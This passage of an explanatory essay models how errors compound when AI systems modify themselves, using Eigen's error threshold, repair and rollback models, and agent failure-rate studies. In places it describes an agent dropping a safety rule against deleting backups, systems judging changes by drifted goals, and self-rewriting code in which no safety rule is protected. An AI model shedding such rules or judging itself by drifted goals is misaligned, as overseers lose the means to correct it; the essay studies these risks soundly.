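For example, if at each step an agent repairs 20% of its existing errors and another 5% cause failure, one error in five is eventually fatal. Doubling the repair rate reduces this to one in nine. But at constant rates, some risk always remains and compounds as before. Even if a system repaired 99.9% of otherwise fatal errors, a billion steps would be as dangerous as a million steps without repair. Repair can prevent eventual failure only if it keeps improving or the system stops making new errors.

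Repair could also get worse. A bug in the part of the system that judges modifications, like the skipped test in the first example, lets later mistakes through. It may even make that part treat correct code as faulty and replace it with something worse. In the model, such a bug lowers r and raises q, so each one makes the next more likely to enter and remain.

Changed goals are less likely to be repaired, since a system judges its work by its current goals. It could find out what its designers originally wanted, but this would change what it tries to do only if its current goals already included following the designers' wishes. Still, because repair is possible, the number of modifications alone doesn't make failure nearly certain.

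### What early success shows

The risks at different steps are unlikely to be independent, because the same flaw can affect many modifications. Suppose a design has a 50% chance of containing a flaw that ruins one modification in ten, and is otherwise safe. Then the chance of surviving a very large number of modifications is close to 50%, not zero. Each success is also evidence against the flaw, so the chance that it exists falls to 26% after ten successful modifications and about 0.003% after 100.

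Early successes are weak evidence against rare flaws. If a design has a 50% chance of having a flaw that ruins one modification in a million, 100 successful modifications leave that chance at almost exactly 50%. A design with this flaw would be nearly certain to fail within a billion modifications.

If you know nothing about the risk per step and consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, the chance of surviving m more steps after n successes is

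(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

A system that has survived 1,000 modifications then has about an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, but only about one chance in a million of surviving another billion. With a known, constant risk of one in 1,000 per modification, the chance of surviving another billion would be far lower, practically zero. But a good record still supports confidence only over a similar number of further modifications, and only if they resemble the earlier ones.

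### How many modifications are needed

These totals depend on the number of modifications, and a billion may be far more than a system needs. At one per second, a billion modifications would take about 32 years, and at one per hour, about 114,000 years. If each modification made a system just 1% better at its work, 1,000 of them would make it about 21,000 times better. Keeping the total risk below 1% over 1,000 modifications requires a risk of about one in 100,000 per modification, which is demanding but much easier to test for than the one in 100 billion required over a billion modifications.

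Only the modifications that a system adopts count towards the total. If an agent tries a million changes on separate copies and adopts ten, its line of descent has ten steps. However, a large search also gives more bad changes a chance to pass the test.

On the other hand, a system that learns continually could change its weights many times a minute, and each change is a self-modification in the broad sense. Making fewer but larger changes doesn't necessarily reduce the total risk. If the risk is proportional to the amount of code changed, ten small rewrites are about as dangerous as one rewrite ten times as large. The number of steps is therefore useful only with an estimate of how risky steps of that size are.

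### Agents that choose almost perfectly

Yudkowsky's argument involves a new accident at each step, but Tětek and colleagues found that losses can grow without one. In their model, described at the start, an agent whose first choices fall short of the best by at most ε can lose up to min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)) after t steps, where γ is its discount factor.

In the proof, a loss of δ from step t onwards equals γ^(t−1)δ when discounted back to the start. The agent's initial choices lose it at most ε by that measure, so γ^(t−1)δ ≤ ε, and therefore δ ≤ ε/γ^(t−1). The loss also can't exceed 1/(1−γ), which is the most the agent has to lose.

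The guarantee weakens faster if the agent discounts more heavily. With ε = 0.01, the agent could lose everything after about 11,500 steps if γ is 0.999, about 920 if γ is 0.99, and only about 67 if γ is 0.9. Designers might use heavy discounting simply because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and they could easily overlook its effect on the guarantee.

The formula limits the average loss over everything that might happen. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the agent could still ruin itself almost immediately in a situation that arises once in 10,000 times, because a loss of 100 with that probability adds up to an average loss of only 0.01.

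If every later version also chose within ε of the best, the loss would never exceed ε. But the guarantee covers only the original agent, which may replace itself with a successor that chooses much worse. Repeating the check on each new version, using the original goals, would fix this, but the model doesn't include anyone who could do that.

An agent that chooses perfectly doesn't get worse over time if its goals, its beliefs about the world or its discount factor are slightly wrong. Being able to modify itself doesn't add to the loss these errors could cause anyway.

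That loss can still be large from the beginning. Tětek and colleagues show that if an agent's beliefs about what will happen next can be off by a probability of ε, its loss is at most

2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is about 99.5 out of 100. The true worst case may be half as large, but that would still be very bad. With ε = 0.0001, the limit falls to about 2. So a small error in beliefs at each step can do great damage even if the error doesn't grow.

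These worst cases are the most an agent could lose under the formula, not forecasts of what it will lose. To lose that much, the agent has to make its small error in exactly the form that does the most harm later. Most small errors would probably do less harm, and some would cancel out. Tětek and colleagues suggest studying errors with a realistic range of sizes instead of a fixed maximum.

### Failure rates in long AI tasks

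No one has recorded enough self-modifications to tell whether the errors in them are independent. The nearest evidence comes from studies of AI agents working on long tasks, where a mistake at one step can also spoil later ones. The agents in these studies don't rewrite themselves, so the results bear on how errors compound but not on how often self-modification goes wrong.

METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, tested agents on 170 tasks and recorded how long each task takes a human. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that the results fit well with a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of the time a human would need, much like the constant decay rate of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks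 will succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks.

The model also predicts that tasks must be about a third as long for an agent to succeed 80% of the time rather than 50%, and about a seventieth as long for 99%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, succeeded 50% of the time on tasks of 59 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks of 15 minutes, which are about a quarter as long. Ord took the model's good fit to the data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

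Humans did better on long tasks than this model predicts. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, which implies a 6% success rate on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%. Perhaps they were better at correcting their mistakes.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, which is more flexible, to METR's data. The failure rate falls during a task if the curve's shape parameter, k, is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. He found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. In February 2026, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew his earlier hypothesis.

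However, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose agents have a 1% chance of failing each minute on half of the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. They will succeed on about 63% of ten-minute tasks and 27% of one-hour tasks. A single constant rate that matched the ten-minute result would predict only 6% at one hour, so the failure rate seems to have fallen even though it is constant within every task. Almost all of the one-hour successes come from the easy half.

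Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the curves METR publishes can't rule out a rising failure rate within tasks, however much data goes into them. Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether the rate rises. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as to succeed once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If agents succeed at both one-hour attempts more often than they succeed at the two-hour task, the failure rate must rise with task length.

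No model showed clear evidence of a falling rate on this test. In the older of METR's two data releases, results for all five of the strongest models pointed to a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only attempts from different batches. In the newer release, results for nine of the ten strongest models did so in the main analysis, but none did when he used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The test also assumes that the mixture of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Even if the result is right, it may only mean that long tasks are harder for AI than the human working time suggests. METR's data therefore don't settle whether errors are independent.

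### When one error leads to another

Experiments that track individual steps give a clearer answer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn the researchers named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. If errors were independent, a model that got 99% of steps right would have an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. The figure of 69 comes from ln(2)/0.01, the same formula as Eigen's limit with σ = 2.

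Accuracy fell as the task went on. Most models got the first step right nearly every time, but even the best model in the main experiment had a better than even chance of making a mistake within 15 turns. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers. The more wrong answers they put in, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even though the record stayed the same length. Larger models lost less accuracy when the record was long, but errors in it still made them less accurate.

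Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have this problem, even when all the earlier answers in the record were wrong. They seem to have worked out each new step without using their previous answers. Removing the earlier record helped the other models. A program that rewrites itself can't avoid the problem so easily, because it runs on code its earlier versions wrote.

Errors also cluster in more realistic work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 attempts by AI agents at programming, computer use and scientific analysis. The programming and computer use attempts had labels for whether each step was correct.

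| Type of work | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

Some of this difference may exist because hard tasks produce more errors throughout, a problem that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns about in observational results. It also reports that one coding agent eventually succeeded with 90.5% of its edits overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit, and task difficulty may partly explain that gap too. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem in the experiment with edited records by changing only the errors.

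If a single error is fatal, a run is more likely to survive when errors come in groups. At the rates for software engineering, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run. If these errors were independent, a run of 28 steps, the average length in that part of the data, would have a 25% chance of containing none. With the grouping in the table, the chance is about 43%, and runs that do go wrong tend to go wrong repeatedly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, likewise concludes that independent errors are a useful starting assumption but not an established law, and that runs tend to go either well or very badly.

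Whether agents recover from mistakes depends largely on the feedback they get. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, software-engineering agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks, because they had less feedback on whether a fix had worked. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake only about one time in seven.

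Lost goals may produce no such feedback until it is too late. *The Horizon Gap* describes how an agent on a long task can lose the safety rules it received at the start. The agent compresses its records to save space, keeping whatever is useful for the task. A rule against deleting backups, for instance, may not come up for hundreds of steps, so the agent can drop it without any effect on its work until it needs more disk space.

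## What would an error threshold for self-improvement look like?

Most mistakes are not fatal, and a system that rewrites itself also makes useful changes. Whether it gets better or worse depends on the balance between its mistakes and its useful changes. Eigen's threshold, L < ln(σ)/μ, similarly balances copying errors against the master sequence's advantage over its mutants. To find an equivalent for self-modification, we first need to know what each term would stand for in a program.

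### Translating the terms

In a genome, a symbol is a letter of DNA or RNA. The best counterpart in a program or neural network is probably a part, meaning the smallest piece that an edit can get wrong independently of the others. A program's characters, instructions and functions don't match a letter very well, and neither do a network's weights. One wrong character can stop a program from running, while one slightly wrong weight among billions usually makes no noticeable difference.

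Length is then the number of parts that have to be correct, which is less than the size of the program because comments and code that never runs don't count.

The error rate μ becomes the chance that a rewrite leaves a given part wrong. A cell makes its errors while copying, at a roughly constant rate per letter. But a computer can copy a file exactly, so a program's errors come mainly from the changes it makes on purpose. Their rate depends on how hard the changes are and how good the system is at making them, so it can differ from one version to the next.

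In self-improvement, the counterpart of selection is the check a system applies to a change before adopting it. Selection has hundreds of chances to remove a mutation that lowers fitness by 1%, because it acts in every generation. A check usually examines a change only once, and if a harmful change gets through, nothing works against it afterwards unless the system looks for old mistakes. A check also covers only what its tests measure, whereas selection acts on anything that affects the number of offspring. But a check can stop a harmful change before it does any damage, while selection removes a mutation only through the harm it does to its carriers.

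A population in the biological sense would consist of the different versions of a program that compete. A million running copies of one version add nothing to its size, because they all have the same mistakes. The population size is one for a program that keeps only its latest version, and larger for a system that keeps an archive of versions, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine.

If the remaining term, σ, is the number of offspring, as in the model of Velten and colleagues, it is 1 for a single line of descent, so ln(σ) is zero and a program of any length exceeds the threshold. This limit need not apply to a self-rewriting program because, unlike Eigen's master sequence, it can make up for damage with improvements.

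### A break-even point

This model is an illustration with made-up numbers. A system proposes one change to itself at a time. With probability b the change is helpful and would multiply the system's competence by 1 + g. With probability h it is harmful and would multiply competence by 1 − d. Otherwise it has no effect. The check keeps a share a of the helpful changes and lets through a share m of the harmful ones, which is its miss rate.

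Because the changes multiply competence, their logarithms add up. Over many proposals, the system therefore improves if

b·a·ln(1 + g) > h·m·|ln(1 − d)|.

The left side is the average gain per proposal and the right side is the average loss. Suppose one proposal in ten would raise competence by 5%, half would lower it by 10%, and the check keeps 80% of the helpful ones. The average gain is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.049, or 0.0039, and the average loss is 0.5 × 0.105 × m, or 0.053m. The two are equal when the miss rate, m, is about 7.4%.

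| Miss rate | Typical competence after 1,000 proposals, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50 |
| 5% | 3.6 |
| 7.4% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.001 |

A system can make many mistakes and still improve. At the break-even point, almost a third of the changes it adopts are harmful. But small differences in the miss rate have large effects over a thousand proposals, much as small differences in fitness do over many generations.

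The table gives typical results, which can differ from averages. At a miss rate of 7.7%, the typical system would get worse, but the average competence of a large number of systems would rise because a few lucky ones would improve enormously. Someone running many systems could keep the lucky ones and discard the others. That isn't possible with a single line of descent, so the stricter figure of 7.4% applies there.

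The break-even miss rate also depends on how often proposals help. If the easy improvements run out and one proposal in a hundred helps instead of one in ten, the break-even rate drops to 0.74%. The same check that was good enough at first may then let the system decline.

Making the check stricter can also make things worse. Suppose a new check cuts the miss rate from 6% to 3% but keeps only 30% of helpful changes instead of 80%. The average loss halves, but the average gain falls by more than half, so a system that was slowly improving starts to decline slowly.

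More damaging mistakes lower the break-even rate. If each harmful change removed 99% of competence instead of 10%, the rate would be about 0.17%. If harmful changes are fatal, the logarithm is infinite, so no miss rate above zero is low enough. This agrees with the earlier result that fatal risks compound. The model leaves out rollback (returning to a stored earlier version), which could undo some of the losses.

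### When the break-even point becomes a ceiling

The size of the system doesn't appear in this model, so mistakes set no ceiling unless their harm grows with size. That happens if every rewrite puts all L parts at risk. Suppose that the system rebuilds every part at each step and gets each one wrong with probability μ. It then makes μL errors per step. If each error gets past the check with probability m and costs the same as before, the system improves only if

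L < b·a·ln(1 + g) / (μ·m·|ln(1 − d)|).

As in Eigen's formula, the maximum length is inversely proportional to the error rate. The table uses the gains from the example and an error rate of one in 10,000 per part.

| Parts (L) | Errors per step | Break-even miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 7.4% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 0.74% |
| 500,000 | 50 | 0.074% |

A system whose miss rate stayed at 1% would stop improving at about 37,000 parts.

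*Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines* (Musso and Feverati, 2011) studies programs in this position. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that follows a list of instructions to write zeros and ones on a tape. Each simulation had 300 machines, which scored points for reproducing the binary digits of π. In every generation, each entry in each instruction could change at random with probability p. The machines then competed in pairs, and the higher scorer left two copies while the other left none.

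An instruction has three entries, so a machine with N working instructions escapes damage with probability (1 − p)^(3N). Because winners double in number, the best machines can last only if this probability is more than one half. The condition is approximately

N < 0.69/(3p).

The 0.69 is again ln(2). Instructions that never run don't count towards the limit, since changing them has no effect.

Musso and Feverati ran 3,740 simulations of 50,000 generations each, and the best machines rarely exceeded the limit. The machines started with one state and gained inactive states at a rate that differed between simulations. Mutations could later activate these states. When new states were plentiful and mutations frequent, the machines approached the limit early and their scores stopped rising. The highest average score was about 51 out of 125, at an intermediate mutation rate of 0.036% per entry.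 The formula allows about 635 working instructions at that rate, and the best machines had 334 on average. Lower rates produced too little variation, while at higher rates the threshold kept the programs short.

More working code generally meant a higher score, so the populations evolved towards the threshold. Musso and Feverati suggest starting with a high mutation rate and lowering it as the programs grow. A self-improving system might likewise need to modify itself more carefully as it grows.

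However, these programs mutated blindly, and every instruction was at risk in every generation. A coding agent usually edits only a few files. If an edit touches only k parts, it introduces about μk errors regardless of the system's size, so errors of this kind don't limit how large the system can be. With edits of 5,000 parts and the same error rate, the break-even miss rate is 7.4% whether the system has 5,000 parts or five billion.

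Interactions between parts can bring the error threshold back. An edit may be correct in itself but clash with code elsewhere, for example by changing the format of a date that another routine reads. Suppose each edited part has a one-in-a-billion chance of clashing with each other part of the system. At 5,000 parts, such clashes are negligible. At 100,000 parts they double the number of errors per edit, and at 10 million parts each edit causes about 50 clashes. With a miss rate of 1%, the system would stop improving at about 640,000 parts.

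The result depends on how the number of interactions grows with the size of the system. If each part interacts with at most ten others, however large the system becomes, the risk per edit stays constant and there is no ceiling on its size. Programmers try to approximate this by dividing programs into modules that exchange information only in a few fixed ways. If every part can affect every other, an edit of any size puts the whole system at risk, much as copying does in Eigen's model.

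The gain from an edit may also depend on the system's size. An edit of 5,000 parts would probably improve a huge system by much less than 5%. If the edit's mistakes also did proportionally less damage, the break-even rate would hardly change and progress would only slow down. But in many programs one fault can disable the whole program, while one improvement helps only a single function. The break-even rate then falls as the system grows, even if the number of errors per edit does not rise.

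### Hidden defects

So far we have assumed that a harmful change does its damage as soon as the system adopts it, but hidden defects do their damage later. If each step adds u hidden defects on average and removes a fraction ρ of those present, their number settles at u/ρ, by the same reasoning as for Muller's fleet of trucks.

A hidden defect can end in two ways. It can surface, meaning that it does visible damage and the system then repairs it, or the system can find it first. Let c be the fraction of hidden defects that surface at each step and r the fraction that the system finds beforehand, so that ρ = c + r. In the long run, the number that surface per step is

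u × c/(c + r).

If the system never searches for hidden defects, r is zero and the formula gives u. Every defect eventually does its damage, however rarely defects surface, which is the software version of "one mutation, one death". Searching breaks this rule because it removes defects before they do any damage, which natural selection cannot do.

Hidden defects can also make early results misleading. Suppose the system from the first example has a check that catches all visible harm, so it gains 0.0039 per step. It also adds a hidden defect every ten steps on average. At each step 1% of its hidden defects surface, and each one that surfaces permanently lowers competence by 10%. If the system never searches for hidden defects, their number climbs slowly towards ten. Gains outweigh losses for about the first 46 steps, and competence rises by about 9%, so someone who watched only the first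 40 steps would see only improvement. Competence then falls, returning to its starting level after about 100 steps and continuing to decline.

If the system also found 4% of its hidden defects at each step, the number hidden at any time would settle at two, and only a fifth of all hidden defects would ever surface. The loss would be about 0.0021 per step, roughly half the gain, so the system would keep improving.

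In this model the number of defects always levels off, so it has no "critical mass" of errors like the one Yampolskiy described. Adding a rule that defects weaken the repair process can produce one. Suppose the system repairs a share of its hidden defects at each step, and this share starts at 5% and falls by half a percentage point for each hidden defect. With 0.1 new defects per step, the number usually settles at about 2.8. But if a run of bad luck pushes it above about 7.2, repairs can no longer keep up and the number grows without limit. If more than 0.125 new defects arrive per step, the number grows without limit even without bad luck.

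Defects might also do harm only in combination, which is perhaps what Yampolskiy meant by errors building on each other. Two defects form one pair, and 20 form 190. If harmful pairs were the main danger, doubling the number of hidden defects would roughly quadruple the damage.

### When competence grows faster than complexity

A more competent system may avoid more errors and catch more of those it makes, but it is probably also more complex. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

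The system in the break-even example can tolerate about 0.037 undetected harmful changes per proposal, which is 7.4% of 0.5. Suppose it starts at 0.02 and each doubling of its competence doubles the number of harmful changes it makes. If each doubling also cuts the share that escapes detection by a factor of 1.5, the number of undetected harmful changes still rises by a third. That number reaches 0.037 when the system is about 4.4 times as competent as it was at the start. This ceiling is stable because a system that overshot it would get worse until it returned to it.

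Now suppose that each doubling cuts the undetected share by a factor of three. The number of undetected errors then falls by a third with every doubling, so the system moves further from the break-even point as it improves, and there is no ceiling. But a weak system that starts with 0.05 undetected errors per proposal loses competence, which makes it miss more errors and lose more competence. The break-even point is now a floor, and this system would have to be about 1.7 times as competent before it could begin to improve.

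Life seems to have followed something like the second course for a while, as its copying and repair enzymes improved. For self-modifying AI, no one has measured how either effect changes with size.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a threshold for a related question, whether gains in AI research ability snowball. In his notation, a is how strongly a small gain in ability raises the productivity of later research, and χ is the share of this effect that survives testing and integration into the next system. The letter σ, which has nothing to do with Eigen's σ, measures how much harder the gain makes further progress, for instance because the easy discoveries are gone. Gains snowball if

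R = χa/σ > 1.

Adding researchers or computers speeds up progress in the basic model but doesn't change R. Sharing improvements between laboratories can change R, because the group's gains can then compound even if no single laboratory's would on its own.

In Burtsev's scenarios, progress becomes harder without bound as researchers approach the limits of their current methods, so R always falls below 1 eventually. In one scenario it peaks at about 1.06, and losing another tenth of the gains in testing would have kept it below 1 throughout. These values are illustrative, and Burtsev says no direct measurements of the main quantities exist.

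Mistakes matter in his model only because work that fails evaluation is lost, which lowers χ. Capability never falls, even when R is below 1 and each improvement contributes less to the next. In a scenario where R never reaches 1, feedback still shortens the time to superintelligence from 96 years to 74. So a system can be above the break-even point and improve steadily without its gains snowballing.

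### Von Neumann's critical size

Von Neumann's critical size is a minimum rather than a maximum. Machines below it can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build more complex ones. In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he described it as a level of "complication", by which he meant roughly the ability to do difficult things. He never defined complication exactly or said where the minimum lay.

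In von Neumann's design, a machine can build another as complex as itself because it works from a blueprint. Without one, it would seem to need everything its product contains as well as the tools to assemble it, so it could only build something simpler than itself. The core of the machine has three parts. A builds whatever the blueprint describes, using loose pieces from its surroundings, and B copies the blueprint without interpreting it. C, a controller, runs A and B in turn, puts the copy into the new machine and releases it. If the blueprint describes all three parts, the new machine is an exact copy of its parent.

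The same machine needs only a longer blueprint to build something larger. As von Neumann noted, the extra complexity comes from the blueprint, which is how a machine can build a machine more complex than itself. Something still has to write that longer blueprint, and random changes could do it, although most would be fatal.

The university lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* point out that von Neumann was not concerned with copying alone, because crystals copy themselves and never become more complex. They interpret the threshold as the minimum complexity needed for evolution by natural selection.

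Von Neumann's threshold concerns which parts a system has, while Eigen's concerns how accurately those parts work. A line of machines could have all of von Neumann's parts and still degenerate because B made too many copying errors. The RNA-copying ribozymes have roughly this problem.

Von Neumann also saw that errors matter more as systems grow. In lectures published after his death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), he calculated how reliable a system's parts would have to be if any failure were fatal. He assumed the human nervous system has 10 billion neurons, each active ten times a second for 60 years, so a neuron could fail no more than once in 2 × 10^20 activations. For a computer with 5,000 vacuum tubes to run for seven hours, a tube could fail no more than once in 10^13 operations.

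He knew that vacuum tubes were not very reliable, and he doubted that neurons were. He concluded that organisms must be able to "operate across errors". An organism ignores errors that don't matter. When an error does matter, the organism bypasses the damaged region and repairs it later if it can. It survives until it has accumulated too many permanent bypasses. In the break-even model, this reduces the damage from each error but not the error rate.

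We don't know the critical size for software. Yampolskiy calls the smallest program that could start improving itself recursively a "minimal genome", and says a brute-force search might find it if it is very small. He guesses the program would need about human-level intelligence, but adds that this may not be enough, because humans have access to their own DNA and still don't understand how it produces their intelligence.

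### Does the critical size apply to language models?

In a July 2026 preprint, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conjecture that self-improving AI has a threshold like von Neumann's. They define it by introspection instead of size, where introspection is a program's ability to simulate its own operation well enough to find and correct its faults. They suggest that below some level of this ability, errors accumulate and progress stalls or reverses, while above it each round of changes brings real gains.

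The preprint's proofs are about abstract programs and start from Kleene's recursion theorem, which implies that a program can reconstruct its own complete source code without being given it. Zhang and colleagues use this to build a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified successor.

They prove that such a program can turn itself into any other program through a finite series of changes, and that it can keep modifying itself until the last one. No part of the code is permanently protected, so a safety rule written into it is secure only if something outside the program enforces it. But the changes need not be improvements. In the proof, the program works through all possible strings in order of length and accepts every change. Reaching a particular string of 100 bits this way could take about 10^30 steps.

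Another theorem comes closer to a threshold. A finite program that can work out and carry out any edit to itself must contain a description of itself and machinery for reading it, as von Neumann's machine does. This holds only if nothing outside the program supplies it with its own code, so it doesn't apply to an AI agent that reads its source files from a disk. Zhang and colleagues accept this exception but regard such a system as dependent on outside support. That dependence may make the system less autonomous, but it gives little reason to expect errors to accumulate.

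They also show that no general procedure can decide, for every possible change, whether it is an improvement. But a self-modifying system doesn't need to judge every change, because it can reject any that it is unable to evaluate.

The strongest guarantee applies to a version of the program that accepts a change only if it has a proof that making the change now is better than continuing to search. Zhang and colleagues prove that this version is equivalent to the Gödel machine, a self-rewriting program designed by Jürgen Schmidhuber. Every change it makes is therefore the best choice by its own measure of success, provided that its axioms are consistent. Introspection without the proof requirement would not provide this guarantee.

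None of these theorems contains an error rate. They don't show that programs without introspection get worse, or that programs with it keep getting better. Zhang and colleagues say that the right structure doesn't guarantee rising performance, and they leave open whether the threshold would be sharp or gradual. They also have no single measure of a language model's complexity that could show how far the model is from the threshold.

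Evolution is hard to reconcile with the broader conjecture. Zhang and colleagues place blind mutation below the threshold, where change is degenerative. Bacteria mutate blindly and can't simulate themselves, yet their lineages have adapted for billions of years with the help of large populations and selection. Introspection may still matter for a single program that plans its own changes and has no rivals to replace it when it fails.

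Zhang and colleagues conclude from published experiments that current language models have only "quasi-introspection", partial and unreliable knowledge of themselves. In one study, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained to predict it, but in another they had no such advantage when predicting their own judgments of grammar.

They also argue that a model could only describe its own weights approximately, because weights are numbers and not symbols, and that the errors would compound with each round of self-modification. But a computer stores weights as finite strings of digits, which it can copy exactly. Any errors would come from an imperfect description and the changes based on it, so their effect would again depend on how many harmful changes passed the check.

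The claim that current models are below the threshold is therefore a judgment about their design, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and doesn't follow from the theorems. Testing the conjecture would require comparing systems that differ in how well they can predict the effects of changes to themselves, and measuring whether the better predictors keep improving for longer.

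## How does directed design differ from blind variation?

A system that can predict the effects of its changes doesn't have to try them at random. Mutations, by contrast, arise whether or not they would help the organism. The psychologist Donald Campbell called this blind variation. In 1960 he proposed that people think creatively in a similar way, by producing ideas blindly and keeping the ones that turn out well.

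Simonton (2013) writes in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* that psychologists then argued about the theory for half a century, partly because neither side had defined "blind". He describes an idea by how likely it is to occur to someone, how useful it is, and how much the person knew beforehand about its usefulness. He calls an idea blind to the extent that the person lacked this knowledge.

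Blind variation need not be random. Trying every key on a ring in order is a blind search, because the order has nothing to do with which key fits. The search is a little less blind if it starts with keys from the lock's manufacturer. *Creativity and Sightedness* (2015) therefore replaces blindness with a scale of "sightedness" from 0 to 1. A self-modifying program could be anywhere on this scale, depending on how well it understands itself.

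### Choosing, combining and testing changes

A designer chooses changes using some understanding of what the system's parts do. An engineer who wants to speed up a program will look for the routine that takes the most time, whereas a random change is as likely to alter an error message as that routine. In the break-even model, this understanding raises the share of proposed changes that help and lowers the share that do harm.

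A designer can also make several changes that work only when made together. Suppose five routines exchange distances in miles and would all work better in kilometres. Converting only one breaks the program. If random mutation had a one-in-a-thousand chance of making each conversion, it would make all five at once about once in 10^15 tries, and selection would remove the partial conversions.

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, compared random mutation with a language model's edits at repairing a short function that adds four bits and reports whether the sum is odd. They put in up to five bugs. Four were wrong variable names, and the fifth made the function divide by three instead of two. They counted how often a single change repaired everything. With random mutation, the success rate fell exponentially as they added bugs, and none of 100,000 attempts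 fixed all five. A small language model trained on programmers' edits could fix all five in one step.

The model did worse when the fifth bug was present, apparently because it was a different kind of bug from the others. The test was also easy for a language model, since a misspelled variable in a familiar function stands out. But the result shows that a directed change can cross a gap that blind mutation almost never crosses.

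Designers can test a change on a separate copy before adopting it, and they can discard some changes without running them. *LLM-Guided Genetic Improvement* (2025) proposes using a small, fast model to predict what an edit does, such as renaming a variable, so that only promising edits go on to slower tests. This saves time, but a poor predictor would also throw away good edits.

### Exact copies and rollback

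Eigen's master sequence survives only through its copies, whereas a computer can store a version of a program exactly and keep it intact however many mistakes the system makes in later rewrites. It can also compute a short fingerprint of the file, which will almost certainly change if the file does.

If a system returns to its best stored version whenever a rewrite turns out worse, its competence cannot stay below that version's for long, but it may stop improving. If each rewrite rebuilds L parts and gets each one wrong with probability μ, a fraction e^(−μL) of rewrites contains no errors. The system therefore needs e^(μL) attempts on average to produce an error-free rewrite.

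| Errors per rewrite (μL) | Attempts needed for one without errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 2.3 | 10 |
| 5 | 150 |
| 10 | 22,000 |
| 20 | 485 million |

With σ = 10, Eigen's master would disappear at 2.3 errors per copy. The system with rollback can keep working at that error rate, because one rewrite in ten is still free of errors and it can keep that one and discard the rest. At 20 errors per rewrite, however, it would wait about 15 years for a clean rewrite, even at one attempt per second. Rollback therefore prevents Eigen's collapse, but at high error rates the system stalls until it learns to make fewer mistakes or smaller changes.

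All this depends on someone being able to tell that the newer version is worse. Suppose the old version succeeds at 80% of tasks and the new one at 79%. If each attempts a separate set of 1,000 tasks, the worse version will get the higher score almost 30% of the time. With 10,000 tasks each, this happens about 4% of the time.

Stored copies can help with this problem too. Fifty changes that each lower the success rate by 0.2 percentage points are very hard to detect one at a time, but together they lower it by ten points. Testing the latest version against the one from 50 steps earlier would easily reveal the decline. A lineage of bacteria has no such record of its ancestors, although biologists sometimes freeze samples to create one.

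If a defect goes unnoticed for 200 versions, rolling back to the last sound version also undoes every improvement made since. It is better to find the faulty change and remove only that. With a test that reveals the defect, finding the change takes about eight trials, because testing the version in the middle of the remaining range rules out half of the candidates each time. Removing the change may be harder if later versions rely on it.

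Rollback also does little to correct changed goals if the system decides when to use it, because the system will compare versions by its current goals. Its designers, or an archived version with the original goals, would have to make the comparison. Rollback restores only the program, so it cannot recover a customer's backups that a faulty version deleted.

### Harris's tree of designs

Harris models a population of AIs that design their own successors, replacing random mutation with a tree of possible programs. Branches lead from each program to the ones it might design, each with some probability. A successor may have little in common with its parent, and no program appears twice. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power people choose to give its descendants.

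In biology, there is a simple rule for fitness when offspring are exact copies of their parents. The population's mean fitness rises in each generation by

variance of fitness / mean fitness.

If half of a population has fitness 1 and the other half has fitness 3, the mean is 2 and the variance is 1. Selection raises the mean by the variance divided by the mean, so the next generation's mean is 2.5. This is a version of the geneticist Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. When offspring differ from their parents, one also has to add the average change in fitness from parent to offspring, which mutation usually makes negative.

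In Harris's tree, a program's successor can differ from it in any way, so mean fitness need not rise. In his simplest example, every program designs exactly one successor. If each successor is less fit than the last, fitness falls towards zero, and selection can't prevent this because there is never a better version to select.

A program's long-run success therefore depends on what its descendants are like. Harris measures this by the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's descendants multiply per generation in the long run. A program with fitness 3 whose successors all have fitness 1 has a lineage exponent of 1. A program with fitness 2 whose successors all have fitness 2 has a lineage exponent of 2, so its descendants will eventually outnumber those of the first program.

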